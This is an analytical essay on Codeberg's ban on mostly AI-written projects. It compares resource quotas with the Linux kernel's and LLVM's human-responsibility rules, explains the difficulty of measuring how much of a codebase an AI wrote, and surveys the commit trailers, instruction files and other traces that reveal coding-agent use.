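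None of these objections depends on how well a programmer checks the output. A careful user can support the same companies and use as much electricity as a careless one, so it makes sense for anyone who accepts SourceHut's reasons to exclude both. Codeberg's concerns about ghost projects and declining collaboration support a total ban less well, because a careful user may run a small program with an active community.

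These arguments fit SourceHut's exceptions less well. SourceHut discourages using an LLM to review code in private but allows it, even though the ethical objections still apply: the LLM uses electricity and often comes from one of the companies SourceHut criticises. The ban would also cover code from a model trained entirely on code whose authors had agreed to it, which the argument about licences doesn't justify.

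## The case for judging resource use or human responsibility instead

A forge can measure a project's disk space and build time exactly, but not how much of its code an agent wrote. Some critics of the "mostly" clause therefore want Codeberg to limit what projects consume, whoever wrote them. The developers of the Linux kernel and of LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, accept AI-written code but require a person to review it and take responsibility for it.

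### Limits on storage, builds and automated activity

Codeberg already has some of the rules on resource use that Ronacher would prefer. It sets figures for storage and expects people who need a lot of CI/CD to ask first. A monthly limit on build time would be the obvious addition.

Suppose the limit were 1,000 minutes a month. Repository B, the agent-built app with no users, builds for eight platforms every night. If each build takes ten minutes, B uses about 2,400 minutes a month, which is over the limit. Its owner could build for three platforms instead, or for all eight once a week, and both the owner and Codeberg could check the result on a usage page. If B's agent started a full set of builds after every change and made 50 changes a day, it would use 4,000 minutes in a single day. A limit would stop that on the first morning, without a moderator having to read the code.

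Storage and build limits would not stop someone from opening hundreds of tiny repositories with a script, but a host could cap how many repositories a new account may create in a day. Codeberg's informal guidelines list projects that agents create autonomously as possibly unwelcome. A cap would limit such projects when their number burdens the site, and the host would not need to find out whether an agent or an ordinary script created them.

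マリウス proposed a more elaborate system in which owners would tick a box to declare that a repository contains LLM-generated code. Codeberg would move those repositories to separate infrastructure with fewer resources, specific quotas and perhaps a charge for usage. Their pages could carry a notice that Codeberg doesn't vouch for the code, or even that it disapproves of LLMs. Codeberg would permanently ban only people who made a false declaration.

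This proposal still depends on authorship, because projects with the box ticked get fewer resources. It is also harsh on repository A, the library begun in 2012, which would have to move to the lesser tier as soon as it contained any LLM-generated code. Owners would have a reason to leave the box unticked, and moderators would again have to work out who wrote what. A limit that applies to every project avoids this. Charging would be a bigger change for Codeberg, which currently sells no exemptions from its limits.

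Browne accepts the complaint about resources and rejects almost everything else in Codeberg's announcement. According to *Codeberg bans vibe-coded projects and Theo regrets donating*, a summary of his video *Codeberg, are you serious?!?*, he would have supported restrictions and donated more if Codeberg had begun by showing how much of its CI/CD went to AI-generated projects with no users. He endorses only one of the guidelines on unwelcome projects, the one about disproportionate resource use.

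### Do AI-written projects use more?

Codeberg and SourceHut both report that vibe-coded projects use more resources than other projects. Codeberg says some of them seem to support more platforms than they have users. SourceHut calls them outliers "as a class" and says they tend to have larger codebases, more frequent commits and complicated CI/CD configurations that waste build minutes. It adds that people often abandon them.

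Neither host's announcement gives figures for build minutes, storage or commits. But the hosts' administrators see the usage data and have little reason to invent a problem, so some AI-written projects are probably very expensive to host, though it is much less certain that a typical one is.

Administrators notice projects that strain the servers. Suppose a forge hosts 5,000 mostly AI-written projects, and 50 of them are among the 100 projects that use the most server resources. An administrator reviewing those 100 would find that half were mostly AI-written. The other 4,950 AI-written projects would not be on that list, and many might be as small as repository C, the 300-line script.

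A fair comparison would need build minutes, storage and commit counts for a random sample of projects, grouped by age and number of developers. Without the grouping, the result could be wrong in either direction, for instance because new projects tend to change faster than old ones and AI-written projects are mostly new. Codeberg and SourceHut already have the usage data, so the difficulty would be establishing who wrote each project.

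Even a strong correlation between AI authorship and resource use would not make authorship the better test. Insurers ask about a driver's age because they cannot observe how carefully that person will drive, but a host can read build minutes from its own records. Even if AI-written projects used ten times as much as others on average, a limit would affect only the projects that exceeded it. Those would include a hand-written app with the same builds as B, which the "mostly" clause allows.

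One problem that individual quotas handle badly is the total load from projects that each stay just inside the limit. If LLMs brought Codeberg another 10,000 users and each stored 700 MiB of Git data, they would take up almost 7 TiB, although none of them would have reached the 750 MiB at which Codeberg expects people to ask for more space. Codeberg could lower the limit, but that would also affect people who write their code by hand.

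Crawler traffic also adds to the server load. Crawlers open every file at every commit, whether or not the file changed, so a project with 500 files and 10,000 commits can give them up to five million pages to load. Git stores an unchanged file only once, so a project like this can take up little disk space and still create a heavy load. If agents do make many more commits than people, a storage quota would miss much of the load they create. Limiting the number of commits or improving defences against crawlers would address this.

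### Trust, licensing and mission

Quotas don't address Codeberg's other objections. One is that people increasingly cannot tell which projects experienced developers maintain and which an LLM generated without meaningful human oversight. Knowing that a small repository is within its storage limit doesn't help a visitor tell which kind it is. マリウス's notices would help, at least where owners told the truth.

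Browne replied that if people cannot tell the two kinds of project apart, the quality must be converging. That doesn't follow, because a visitor can see tidy code and a confident description but not whether anyone understands the program well enough to fix it next year. Codeberg complains that some people instruct their LLMs to hide their traces, and Browne makes a better point when he says hostile announcements encourage this. A limit on build time gives nobody a reason to hide how they wrote their code.

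Licensing has little to do with size either. Codeberg accuses LLMs of "license laundering", meaning they reproduce copyleft code from their training data without its licence conditions. A program containing such code could be only a few kilobytes.

Codeberg also wants its terms to send "a strong signal" about its mission, and SourceHut says its own reasons are mainly political and ethical. People who object to AI companies or to the electricity that LLMs use would still object to an AI-written project that used few of the host's resources. マリウス sees this as the problem with such rules. He worries that a host that excludes one unpopular category will find it easier to exclude the next. He also doesn't accept that a project needs a community to deserve hosting, since he has published small tools for decades, all written by hand, and none of them ever had a community.

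The case for quotas depends on what Codeberg wants the clause to do. Quotas would protect its donors' money better than a rule about authorship, because they apply to whatever is using the servers, but they would not make Codeberg a place for software that people write together.

### What the Linux kernel requires

Rules about human responsibility come closer to the concern about trust. Kernel developers propose changes as patches, which they usually send by email, and each patch needs a "Signed-off-by" line. With this line, a contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement about their right to submit the code under the project's licence. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, only humans can legally do this, so AI agents must not add the line. The person who submits the patch is responsible for:

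- reviewing all the AI-generated code;
- ensuring that it complies with the kernel's licensing requirements;
- adding their own Signed-off-by line;
- taking full responsibility for the contribution.

An assistant that finds a bug must also write a fix and check that it works. It must never send anything to the maintainers itself.

A companion document, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, covers disclosure. It applies when a tool created "a meaningful amount" of a contribution, such as a single new sorting function from a chatbot or a file that an assistant generated and a person then cleaned up. Spelling corrections, simple code completion and renamed variables are exempt. Contributors should say which tools they used, which parts of the work the tools affected and how they tested it. If a short set of prompts produced most of the code, they should include the prompts. They must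 understand everything they submit and be able to defend it.

Linux kernel maintainers may treat a patch with AI-generated content like any other, ask for extra testing or reject it. Under the kernel's guidelines, contributors can expect more scrutiny the more of the patch a tool generated, but there is no AI-written share at which a patch becomes inadmissible.

Until October 2026, kernel maintainers also asked for an "Assisted-by" tag on AI-assisted commits. The tag named the model until Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* shortened it to "Assisted-by: LLM" because he thought the names gave software companies free advertising. Maintainers decided to drop the tag at a summit in Prague on 8 October. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported that about 10% of 18,533 recent commits had the tag, although developers believed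 that AI use was much more widespread. Many contributors had never heard of the requirement, and others deliberately ignored it. Stoakes (2026), in the mailing-list reply *Re*, quoted the developer Vlastimil Babka's objection that nobody could enforce the tag because contributors could deny having used an LLM.

The Linux guidelines on generated content still call for transparency, so the headline of Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) goes too far. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes a report from the summit that says maintainers still want to know how a patch came about. They now prefer to read this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. *Corporate Linux* objects that when somebody finds a serious defect years later, it will be hard to determine whether an LLM introduced it.

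Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, opposes any rule against particular tools and expects developers to "understand what they are doing". He tried this approach himself the same month. According to Slashdot, he posted ten patches to speed up the kernel when many processors read one file at the same time. Claude Code had written the implementation and tests under his direction, and he ran the benchmarks himself. Few people understand the kernel better than Torvalds, but he still needed reviewers to check the code. They found a race condition, a bug that depends on the exact timing of two operations, and he handed the work to another developer.

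### What LLVM requires

LLVM also lets contributors use any tools they like, provided there is "a human in the loop". The contributor must read and review all LLM-generated code or text before asking anyone else to look at it, and should be able to answer questions about it during review. LLVM always treats the contributor as the author and holds them fully accountable for the work. Contributions with substantial generated content need a label, for instance in the commit message or pull request description.

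LLVM still forbids some uses of AI. Agents, except for one bot that maintains build files, may not act in its online spaces without a person's approval. Nobody may use AI tools to fix issues set aside for beginners, because those issues exist to teach newcomers the code.

LLVM explained in *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions (#154441)* that it adopted the policy after an increase in "nuisance contributions" during 2025. LLVM expects every change to be worth more to the project than the effort of reviewing it, and calls contributions that fail this test "extractive". A maintainer who thinks a pull request breaks the policy posts a standard reply asking the contributor to justify it. If the contributor doesn't improve the pull request, moderators can lock the conversation.

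Maintainers can do all this without establishing how much of the code an LLM wrote. LLVM states that its labels are meant to help reviewers, not to track which parts of the program are generated, so the labels can't reliably show whether LLVM itself is "mostly" AI-written.

### The four repositories under both rules

A host would have to adapt these policies to apply them to whole repositories. In the table, the responsibility rule requires a named owner to disclose the AI-written code, to have reviewed it and to be able to answer questions about it. The resource limit consists of the hypothetical 1,000 build minutes a month and Codeberg's storage figures.

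| Repository | Resource limit | Responsibility rule |
|---|---|---|
| A: a library begun in 2012, whose maintainer now uses Claude Code every day | Passes, if its builds and storage are ordinary | Passes, if the maintainer reviews the agent's work |
| B: an agent-built app with no users and heavy builds | Fails until the owner cuts the builds | Fails if the developer has not read the code; otherwise passes, despite the builds |
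| C: a 300-line script written by Codex | Passes | Passes, once the owner has read 300 lines |
| D: an LLM-written tool for storing prompts | Passes while it stays small | Passes, if the owner understands the code |

Codeberg and the supporters of quotas agree about B as it stands, but they would disagree if its owner cut the builds. B would then have the same right to stay as any other project under a resource limit, but on Codeberg it would still break the clause and could stay only if moderators tolerated it.

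The clause and the two alternatives differ more on D. Codeberg prohibits D under the clause and may also object to its purpose, but neither alternative gives a moderator a reason to object to its storing prompts. A also fares better under the alternatives, because its maintainer would no longer have to worry about the agent's lines eventually outnumbering the older ones.

The responsibility rule works least well for B. If the developer reads every line, B complies and can keep building for eight platforms every night. A host that adopted the rule would still need to limit resource use.

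### A rule for reviewers on a site without them

Like Godot's maintainers, kernel and LLVM maintainers can question contributors during review. The kernel project has also recently added to its review capacity. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that it has secured a budget for LLM-based review and runs several models on each patch. Codeberg's moderators do not review contributions, and they could not question the owners of thousands of programs.

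The purpose of the rule also changes when a host adopts it. LLVM's rule is meant to save reviewers from reading code that the contributor hasn't read. C's owner asks nobody to review anything, so a carelessly written script on a personal page wastes no reviewer's time. The script could harm someone who runs it, but that is true whether a person or an AI wrote it.

A host could instead require owners to disclose substantial AI use, and contact them only if another user reported malicious code or a licence violation. Owners would keep the project if they investigated the report and fixed the problem, but might lose it if they could not explain the code or never replied. Moderators would investigate a specific complaint and would not need to calculate how much of the code AI wrote. However, Codeberg would need to apply the same procedure to hand-written projects. Otherwise, an abandoned AI-written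 program would have to meet a standard that thousands of other abandoned programs do not.

Disclosure would remain the unreliable part. The kernel had reviewers and a checking script that handled the tag, but its maintainers still could not assume that a missing tag meant nobody had used AI. A forge that anyone can join for free should expect less cooperation than the kernel got, particularly if owners who disclose get smaller quotas or a warning on their page.

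## Whether "mostly" can be measured

An owner who wants to tell Codeberg truthfully how much of a project an AI wrote first has to decide what to count. Depending on which reasonable measure the owner chooses, the same repository can be 10% or 60% AI-written, even if everybody agrees about who wrote what.

### Five ways to count

The obvious way to measure how much of a project is AI-generated is to count lines. Git's blame command lists each line of a file with the last commit that changed it, and a short script can total the results across all files. But git blame cannot show whether a person, an AI or both made a change, as Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out. The count also requires knowing which commits came from an AI agent, which commit trailers sometimes show.

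Suppose a repository has 50,000 lines. People wrote 20,000 of them, none of which are tests. An agent was the last to edit the other 30,000, of which 18,000 are tests. The agent made 200 of the project's 2,000 commits. Over the years, people have added 70,000 lines, most of which were later deleted or replaced, and the agent has added 35,000.

| Measure | Data needed | AI share in the example |
|---|---|---|
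| Surviving lines | Git blame for every file; a list of the agent's commits | 60% (30,000 of 50,000) |
| Surviving lines, leaving out tests | The same, and a way to recognise test files | 37.5% (12,000 of 32,000) |
| Lines ever added | The number of lines each commit added; a list of the agent's commits | 33% (35,000 of 105,000) |
| Commits | A list of the agent's commits | 10% (200 of 2,000) |
| Decisions about design and review | Prompts, agent logs, design discussions and review comments | No figure without a rule for counting decisions |

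The project breaks Codeberg's rule on the first measure and complies on the next three. The word "consist" favours the first, since tests are part of the present code. On that reading, the owner could comply by deleting a little over 10,000 lines of the agent's tests, which would add no human-written code and would probably make the program less reliable. Leaving tests out of the count removes this incentive, but it leaves nothing to count in a repository that contains only a test suite.

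Counting commits tends to understate an agent's share of the code. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon et al., 2026) looked for traces of coding agents in 128,018 GitHub projects and found that the median AI-assisted commit added 31 lines, compared with 11 for the median human commit. If every commit were of median size, an agent that made 26% of the commits would add half of the new lines. The count also depends on whether a team squashes all the commits in a pull request into one before merging it.

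Counting decisions comes closest to measuring what many people dislike about vibe coding. Someone who chose the database, rejected two designs and reviewed every change has done work that a line count doesn't measure. But the clause is about who wrote the code, and decisions have no natural unit, since choosing a database and naming a variable would each count as one.

*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) avoids the problem by treating the person who directs the work as its author, however much of the code an agent wrote. This makes clear who is responsible, but it also means that no project directed by a person could count as "mostly" AI-written. The paper relied on session logs to record how the code was produced, and found that AI-written summaries of those logs abbreviated or obscured the agent's decisions.

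Review is easier to count. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured the share of pull requests that someone other than the author had formally reviewed. This is a reasonable measure for a large team, but a developer who works alone scores zero even if they type every line.

### Aider's count of its own code

Aider, an open-source coding tool, labels the commits it makes, so its developers can measure its share of its own code unusually well. In May 2024, the tool had made 15% of the commits in its repository but accounted for only about 7% of the surviving lines, or 1,022 of 14,219 (Aider, 2024). Of those 1,022 lines, 371 were in tests. The tool had inserted about 4,800 lines in all, and git blame still attributed only about a fifth of them to it. Its developers thought 7% was probably a significant undercount because they periodically ran Black,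 a code formatter, which hid who had first written many lines.

For most larger releases, Aider's developers now publish the percentage of new code that Aider wrote. According to Aider's *FAQ*, they use a method similar to git blame to identify who wrote each new line. They count only source code, not documentation or the files that hold prompts.

According to Aider's *Release history*, the tool usually writes 70–80% of the new code in each release, but its share varies widely. It wrote 79% in version 0.84.0, 21% in 0.85.0 and 88% in 0.86.0. It wrote 0% in version 0.76.1, which added a single option.

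These percentages cover only new code, so they do not show what share of the whole program Aider wrote. If Aider wrote 75% of all lines added after the May 2024 count and nobody deleted anything, the project would need about 24,000 more lines before Aider had written half of it. An owner could therefore publish figures of around 75% for several releases in a row and still comply with Codeberg's clause.

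### Lines with more than one author

Other tools record authorship while an agent works. Git AI, an extension for Git that is now part of OpenAI, has agents mark the lines they write and stores the record in notes attached to each commit. Its creator started the project after finding that the dashboards of Claude Code and Cursor, another coding agent, showed counts of inserted lines that were never close to GitHub's count of the lines he had added.

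Git AI's *Commit Stats* sorts added lines into AI, human and unknown. The unknown group could be large in an older repository, because the tool cannot record work done before the owner installed it. If 20,000 of 50,000 lines came from an AI, 10,000 from people and 20,000 from an unknown source, the AI share could be from 40% to 80%.

The way such a tool attributes lines also affects the result. In April 2026, Git AI (2026) fixed a bug that had credited people with some lines between AI edits, and began to count those lines as AI-written. A project that is close to half AI-written could therefore pass the threshold because its owner updated the tool.

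Code that has been rewritten is harder to attribute. If a person renames one variable in a line that an agent wrote, git blame attributes the whole line to the person. Tracybot, an extension for the editor VS Code, instead compares the old and new versions of each changed block. The block keeps its AI label if their similarity score is above 0.75, a threshold that users can change (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, *Tracybot*, 2026). Albu, Rosa and colleagues showed 24 people five examples, and in four of them more than 83% agreed with the tool's attribution. But participants found a choice between "human" and "agent" too simple for code that an LLM wrote and a developer later changed.

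Some tools therefore have a third category. whogitit distinguishes AI-written lines that a programmer accepted unchanged from those the programmer modified. Cursor's *Agent Trace*, a proposed standard for recording authorship, has a "mixed" type for AI output that a person edited and for human code that an AI edited. A third category describes the code more accurately, but somebody still has to decide whether the mixed lines count as AI-generated before applying a rule about "mostly".

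Mixed human and AI work is common enough to matter. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports an audit of 325 merged pull requests credited to coding agents in a public dataset. The auditor labelled 67.1% as the agent's work, 21.8% as mixed and 6.2% as human.

Reformatting causes the opposite error. In the 50,000-line example, suppose people wrote 6,000 of the 30,000 lines the agent last touched, and the agent only changed the indentation of those 6,000. The agent then wrote 24,000 lines, or 48%, so the project complies. Git blame can ignore changes in spacing, but it can still attribute human-written code to the agent when the agent renames a variable or splits a long statement over several lines.

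Tracking individual words and symbols identifies the commit that introduced a piece of code more accurately than tracking lines. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which this method found the right commit in 94.5% to 99.2% of cases, compared with 75% to 91% for line-level blame. Errors of that size matter little for a project measured at 95% AI-generated, but they could change whether one measured at 55% counts as "mostly" AI-generated.

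Autocompletion usually can't be counted. A programmer types half a line, an LLM suggests the rest, and Git records the result as the programmer's. As Robbes and colleagues note, this kind of help leaves no explicit trace in a repository. Godot and the Linux kernel treat simple completion as minor. Codeberg could do the same, but some completion tools will also write a whole function from a one-line comment.

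When an LLM translates a program into another programming language, it writes all the code but does almost none of the design. Suppose a programmer spent years on a 10,000-line C program and then had an agent translate it into Rust. A line count would rate the Rust version as 100% AI-generated, although the programmer devised the algorithms and the structure. Read literally, the clause probably prohibits the Rust version. It would not apply if the programmer had used a conventional translator that follows fixed rules, because that isn't generative AI. Codeberg's guideline on pre-LLM history might still allow the project, particularly if the C version is in the same repository.

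### Copied code, forks and growth over time

Many repositories contain libraries that other people wrote. If the owner of the 50,000-line project copied in a hand-written library of 15,000 lines, the agent's share would fall from 60% to 46%, although the owner's own work had not changed. If the count included such code, people could comply by adding libraries.

Excluding third-party and automatically generated files can have a large effect on the measured AI share. In the 215 repositories that Rahman and colleagues studied, such files accounted for 34.1% of the lines in human pull requests, compared with under 4% of the lines in agents' pull requests. These figures imply that excluding the files raised the agents' share of all added lines from roughly 30% to roughly 40%.

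A fork, which is a copy developed separately, raises a similar question. If its owner takes a hand-written program of 100,000 lines and has an agent add 5,000, AI wrote all of the owner's contribution but less than 5% of the repository. The fork complies because the clause refers to what the project consists of. By the same reasoning, a mirror has the same AI share as the original, even though nobody develops the program on Codeberg. Researchers who survey many repositories avoid counting the same code twice. Robbes and colleagues excluded forks, and Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, corrected for copies in their census of more than 180 million repositories.

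Khosravani and Mockus also found that projects tend to adopt agents either at the very start or after years of development. Projects that start with an agent may be mostly AI-written from the first week, while older ones get there slowly. If an agent adds 1,000 lines a month to 50,000 hand-written ones and nobody deletes anything, it will take 50 months to write half of the code. If it replaces 1,000 hand-written lines a month instead, it will take 25. The owner may not notice when the project passes half, and a large deletion of agent-written code could bring it back below.

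### Estimates for public code

Researchers have tried to estimate how much public code AI writes, but most of their figures cannot be applied to a single project. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti et al., 2025) trained a classifier to tell human-written Python functions from AI-written ones, then applied it to code on GitHub. The human examples were written in 2018, before capable LLMs existed. To produce the AI examples, one LLM described each human function in English and another wrote a new function from the description.

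*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) reports an estimate, based on data from 170,000 developers, that AI generated about 29–30% of Python functions from US contributors by the end of 2024. The estimate comes from a classifier that may be wrong about many individual functions and still give a useful average, so it reveals little about any one repository. It also predates the spread of coding agents.

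Later studies mostly count traces that agents leave. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) found 7.79 million commits on GitHub that named Claude as a co-author, made by 185,517 people over 13 months. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests to open-source AI projects by the second quarter of 2026, and treats that figure as a minimum.

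The number of AI agent commits researchers find depends heavily on which signals they search for. Khosravani and Mockus combined several signals to identify 850,157 Claude Code commits in data from October 2025. Searching only for the agent's own account would have found 3.3% of them.

Robbes and colleagues come closest to showing how many projects are near Codeberg's threshold for "mostly". They estimated that 22% to 29% of the projects they examined had adopted coding agents by February 2026. For projects with visible AI-assisted commits, they calculated what share of all commits since adoption were AI-assisted. The share was under 20% in about 76% of these projects and more than half in 5.25%, including 3.09% where it was at least three quarters.

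The remaining 19% or so were between 20% and 50%. Since AI-assisted commits tend to be larger, AI may have added most of the new lines in some of these projects. But the figures exclude code written before a project adopted an agent, so AI's share of the surviving code would be lower in older projects.

The sample also excluded projects with fewer than 10 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users) or fewer than 5,000 lines of code, so it missed most apps like repository B, which an agent built and nobody uses, and all scripts as short as C. Owners can also turn off the traces that agents leave. The true number of mostly AI-written projects is probably much higher than these percentages suggest, but many of the missing ones would be easy to classify because an agent wrote nearly everything in them.

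### Clear cases and Ronacher's projects

Other developers share Ronacher's inability to say what percentage of their own projects is AI-generated. In interviews for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026), participants said they had difficulty separating AI-generated code from their own, and one found it annoying when the two became interleaved in uncommitted work. A tool such as Git AI would help with future work but could not show who wrote the existing code.

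Nobody needs a percentage to classify an app that an agent built from an empty folder, as Codeberg's case-by-case approach implies, and many projects are this clear. Someone who cannot tell whether a project is 40% or 70% AI-generated can usually still rule out 5% and 95%.

Better measurement would not fully solve Ronacher's problem, though. When a person and an agent have repeatedly rewritten each other's code, the percentage that is AI-generated depends on how much a person must rewrite a line before it counts as human-written, and programmers have no agreed rule for that. Ronacher is also well placed to know how his projects were made, and a moderator would know less.

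The meaning of "mostly" is clear when every reasonable way of counting the code gives the same answer. It clearly applies to the agent-built app (B), the script (C) and the prompt manager (D), because AI wrote essentially all of their code. It does not apply to a hand-written program whose maintainer has accepted a few AI-generated pull requests, or to one whose author uses an LLM only to complete lines. It also does not apply to the library begun in 2012 (A), as long as the agent's work remains a small part of it.

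The 50,000-line project is already a matter of discretion, and A will become one after some years of daily agent use. AI drafts that a person has substantially rewritten are also matters of discretion, as are translations of hand-written programs, despite the rule's literal wording. Codeberg could leave fewer cases to discretion by announcing that it counts surviving lines and excludes tests and third-party code, but it would still need a rule for mixed lines. It could also treat a project as "mostly" AI-written only if the project meets that description both with and without tests, and whether mixed lines are counted as AI-written or human-written. The 50,000-line project would then stay, and moderators would not have to calculate an exact percentage for any project.

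## What commits and project files reveal about AI use

A public repository often contains signs of AI use that a moderator can check before asking the owner anything. Some are explicit, such as a commit message that names an AI tool. Others, such as an unusually large commit, only raise suspicion. None directly measures how much of the code an AI wrote.

### A commit that names Claude

Here is an invented commit, roughly as Git would display it:

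```
commit 7c1e4a9
Author: Maria Brandt <maria@example.org>
Date:   Tue Jun 9 21:14:07 2026 +0200

    Skip photos that have no date

    The script stopped when a photo had no capture date.
    It now leaves these photos alone and lists them at the end.

    Co-Authored-By: Claude Sonnet 4.6 <noreply@anthropic.com>
```

The first line is an identifier that Git calculates from the contents of the commit. Git takes Maria's name and email address from the settings on her computer and the time from its clock, without verifying any of them. A one-line summary and a longer description follow. Maria may have written them, but coding agents often write the commit message.

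The last line is the commit trailer. Programmers use "Co-Authored-By" to credit others who worked on a commit, and sites such as GitHub show them as additional authors. Here it names the Claude model active in the session, followed by Anthropic's no-reply address.

This trailer is good evidence that Claude Code took part in the commit, but it doesn't show what Claude Code did. It may have written the whole change, or Maria may have fixed the bug herself and asked it only to run the tests and make the commit. The trailer also doesn't show how much of the code she read. If her project combines ten commits into one when it merges a pull request, a single trailer can cover nine commits that she wrote by hand.

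### What Claude Code, Codex and Copilot record

Claude Code adds the trailer by default. According to Anthropic's June 2026 documentation, it also adds a line to its pull request descriptions and, in sessions run on the web or by remote control, a link to the session. Users can reword or switch off each of these, for one project or for all their projects. Newer versions have a single switch for all of them, but as VelvetShark points out, it affects only new commits. If a project's trailers stop in August, its owner may have stopped using Claude Code or only changed a setting. Moderators can't see a personal setting, because it stays on the owner's computer.

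Codex has been much less visible. Until early 2026, its commits looked exactly like a person's, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026). OpenAI then created a trailer that names Codex as co-author, but in May 2026, OpenAI's *Config basics* listed the feature that adds it as experimental and off by default. Users who turn it on can still change the trailer or leave it out, according to OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*. By September, both options had disappeared from their usual places in the Chinese version of that page, *示例配置*. OpenAI may have dropped the trailer or changed how it works, so moderators should not expect to find one.

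Someone analysing AI-assisted commits asked on OpenAI's forum whether Codex adds any metadata to commits by default (*Does OpenAI Codex add any default commit-level metadata in Git workflows?*). In their dataset, Claude's commits often had a co-author line and Copilot's were recognisable from the author's name or address, but Codex's had neither.

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, counted traces of many agents on GitHub on 20 October 2025. They found about 2.7 million commits with Claude Code's usual address and 305 with an OpenAI address for Codex. Codex was more common than that count suggests, since a search for branch names beginning with "codex/" had about 2.1 million matches. Programmers often create a branch, which is a separate line of development, for a pull request, but a developer who works alone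 may never open a pull request. A Codeberg moderator who searched only for trailers would therefore find many Claude users and hardly any Codex users, although the clause names both tools.

Some agents appear as the author of a commit. GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which runs in the cloud, is listed as the author of every commit it makes, and the person who gave it the task is listed as the co-author. Each commit also links to the session logs, as GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains. The logs are far better evidence than a name for a moderator who can open them, because they show what the agent did. Codex also keeps detailed session records and links to them from its pull requests, but Robbes and colleagues found that outsiders could not open them.

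A search of commit metadata can miss disclosed AI use or mistake a person for an AI tool. Tietze (2025), in *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software*, names Claude Code as the author of its commits. His settings leave out the co-author trailer, so a search for trailers alone would miss these commits, even though he discloses more than most people do. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) searched the author and co-author fields for "claude", "cursor" and "copilot" to find agent commits. That search would also match a programmer with the French first name Claude, so the email address is worth checking.

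A missing trailer is only weak evidence that a project's owner didn't use AI. The owner may use a tool that doesn't add one, copy code from a chatbot or prefer short commit messages. Among the projects where Robbes and colleagues found signs of a coding agent, more than 40% had none in their commits.

### Instruction files, plans and leftover prompts

Many projects contain instruction files for agents. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, and Codex and many other agents read AGENTS.md. These files typically describe how the code is organised, how to run the tests and which conventions to follow.

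An instruction file shows that somebody prepared the project for an agent, but the agent may never have made a commit. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) reports that 4,738 of 36,710 repositories contained configuration files for at least one of five AI coding tools. Of those, 3,392 also had commits with visible AI involvement, 148,519 in all. The other 28% had no such commits. Some of their owners probably used agents that left no trace, while others may have tried an agent once and given up. Maintainers could also use AGENTS.md to tell agents that the project doesn't accept their work.

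Some file names are ambiguous evidence of AI use. Users of the AI coding tool Aider often keep its instructions in CONVENTIONS.md, but many projects use that name for coding rules written for people.

The absence of an instruction file is also weak evidence. Robbes and colleagues estimated that 20% of projects with agent files keep all of them out of the public repository. They identified these projects by the file names in .gitignore, a public list of files that Git should leave out. A name on that list suggests somebody has used an agent on their own copy of the project, or expected to.

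Plans can be more informative. Some agents write a plan before starting on a feature, and the owner may save it in the repository. If a plan describes an import function in detail and the next commit adds the function as described, an agent probably wrote at least part of that code. A plan with no matching code may just be an idea the owner abandoned.

Prompts rarely end up in a repository, except when a user assigns an issue to an agent and the issue text serves as the prompt. A leftover prompt to rewrite a file shows that somebody gave an agent that instruction, but not that they kept the result. Repository D is the tool for storing prompts, so a folder of prompts there might only be sample data.

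### Statements by the owner

The README, the introductory page of a repository, is sometimes the only place where an owner says how much AI contributed. Release notes and contribution policies can also contain this information. *Open Slopware*, a list of free software with links to AI, quotes a statement that version 2.18.0 of the notification service ntfy had "14,997 added lines of code" by Cursor and Claude. That figure is unusually precise, but it covers only one release, so a moderator would still need to know how much other code ntfy contains. The list also cites a policy acknowledging that the error-tracking program GlitchTip has had plenty of AI assistance, but the policy gives no figure.

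Owners can also exaggerate their use of AI, since saying "I built this in a weekend with AI" may attract more attention to the program. A policy that allows AI-assisted contributions shows only that the maintainers would accept them.

If the public record is unclear, a moderator can ask the owner. Repositories rarely show how closely somebody supervised an agent or whether they edited its code before committing it, so the owner may be the only person who knows. If the owner admits that Codex wrote the whole program, that settles the question. A denial is less conclusive, but if the owner gives a detailed account of how the code was written, the moderator can compare it with the project's history.

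Honest owners may have few records of how they used AI, though. Claude Code deletes its session files after 30 days by default, so an owner asked in December about code from June may have only memory to rely on.

### Size and timing

AI-assisted commits tend to be larger than human ones, but the size or timing of commits doesn't reliably show whether AI wrote the code. Someone who adds 20,000 lines at once may have spent two years writing the program on their own computer. Four 300-line commits within ten minutes look like an agent's work, but a programmer who worked offline all week could also produce them by splitting up the week's work on Friday evening.

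A change in one person's habits is more revealing. Suppose a developer made about 40 commits a month from 2018 to 2025 and now makes 900. More free time could explain a rise to 80, but hardly to 900. Even so, a moderator should look at a few of the commits, because a script that saves weather data every hour makes 720 a month without any AI. Robbes and colleagues suggest using changes in commit rate to find unlabelled agent work, but caution that researchers would have to evaluate such methods carefully.

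They also mention emojis and unusually thorough descriptions as possible signs. These are risky grounds for an accusation, because conscientious people write thorough descriptions too, and Codeberg already complains of false accusations.

### How often the traces are right

Explicit traces are usually correct. For their survey of GitHub projects, Robbes and colleagues compiled 196 search rules covering 63 coding agents. The rules look for the names of agents' files, accounts and branches, and for labels on pull requests. Two of the researchers then checked each item in three random samples of the results:

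| Kind of trace | Checked | Confirmed | Borderline | Wrong | No longer available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 400 | 370 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
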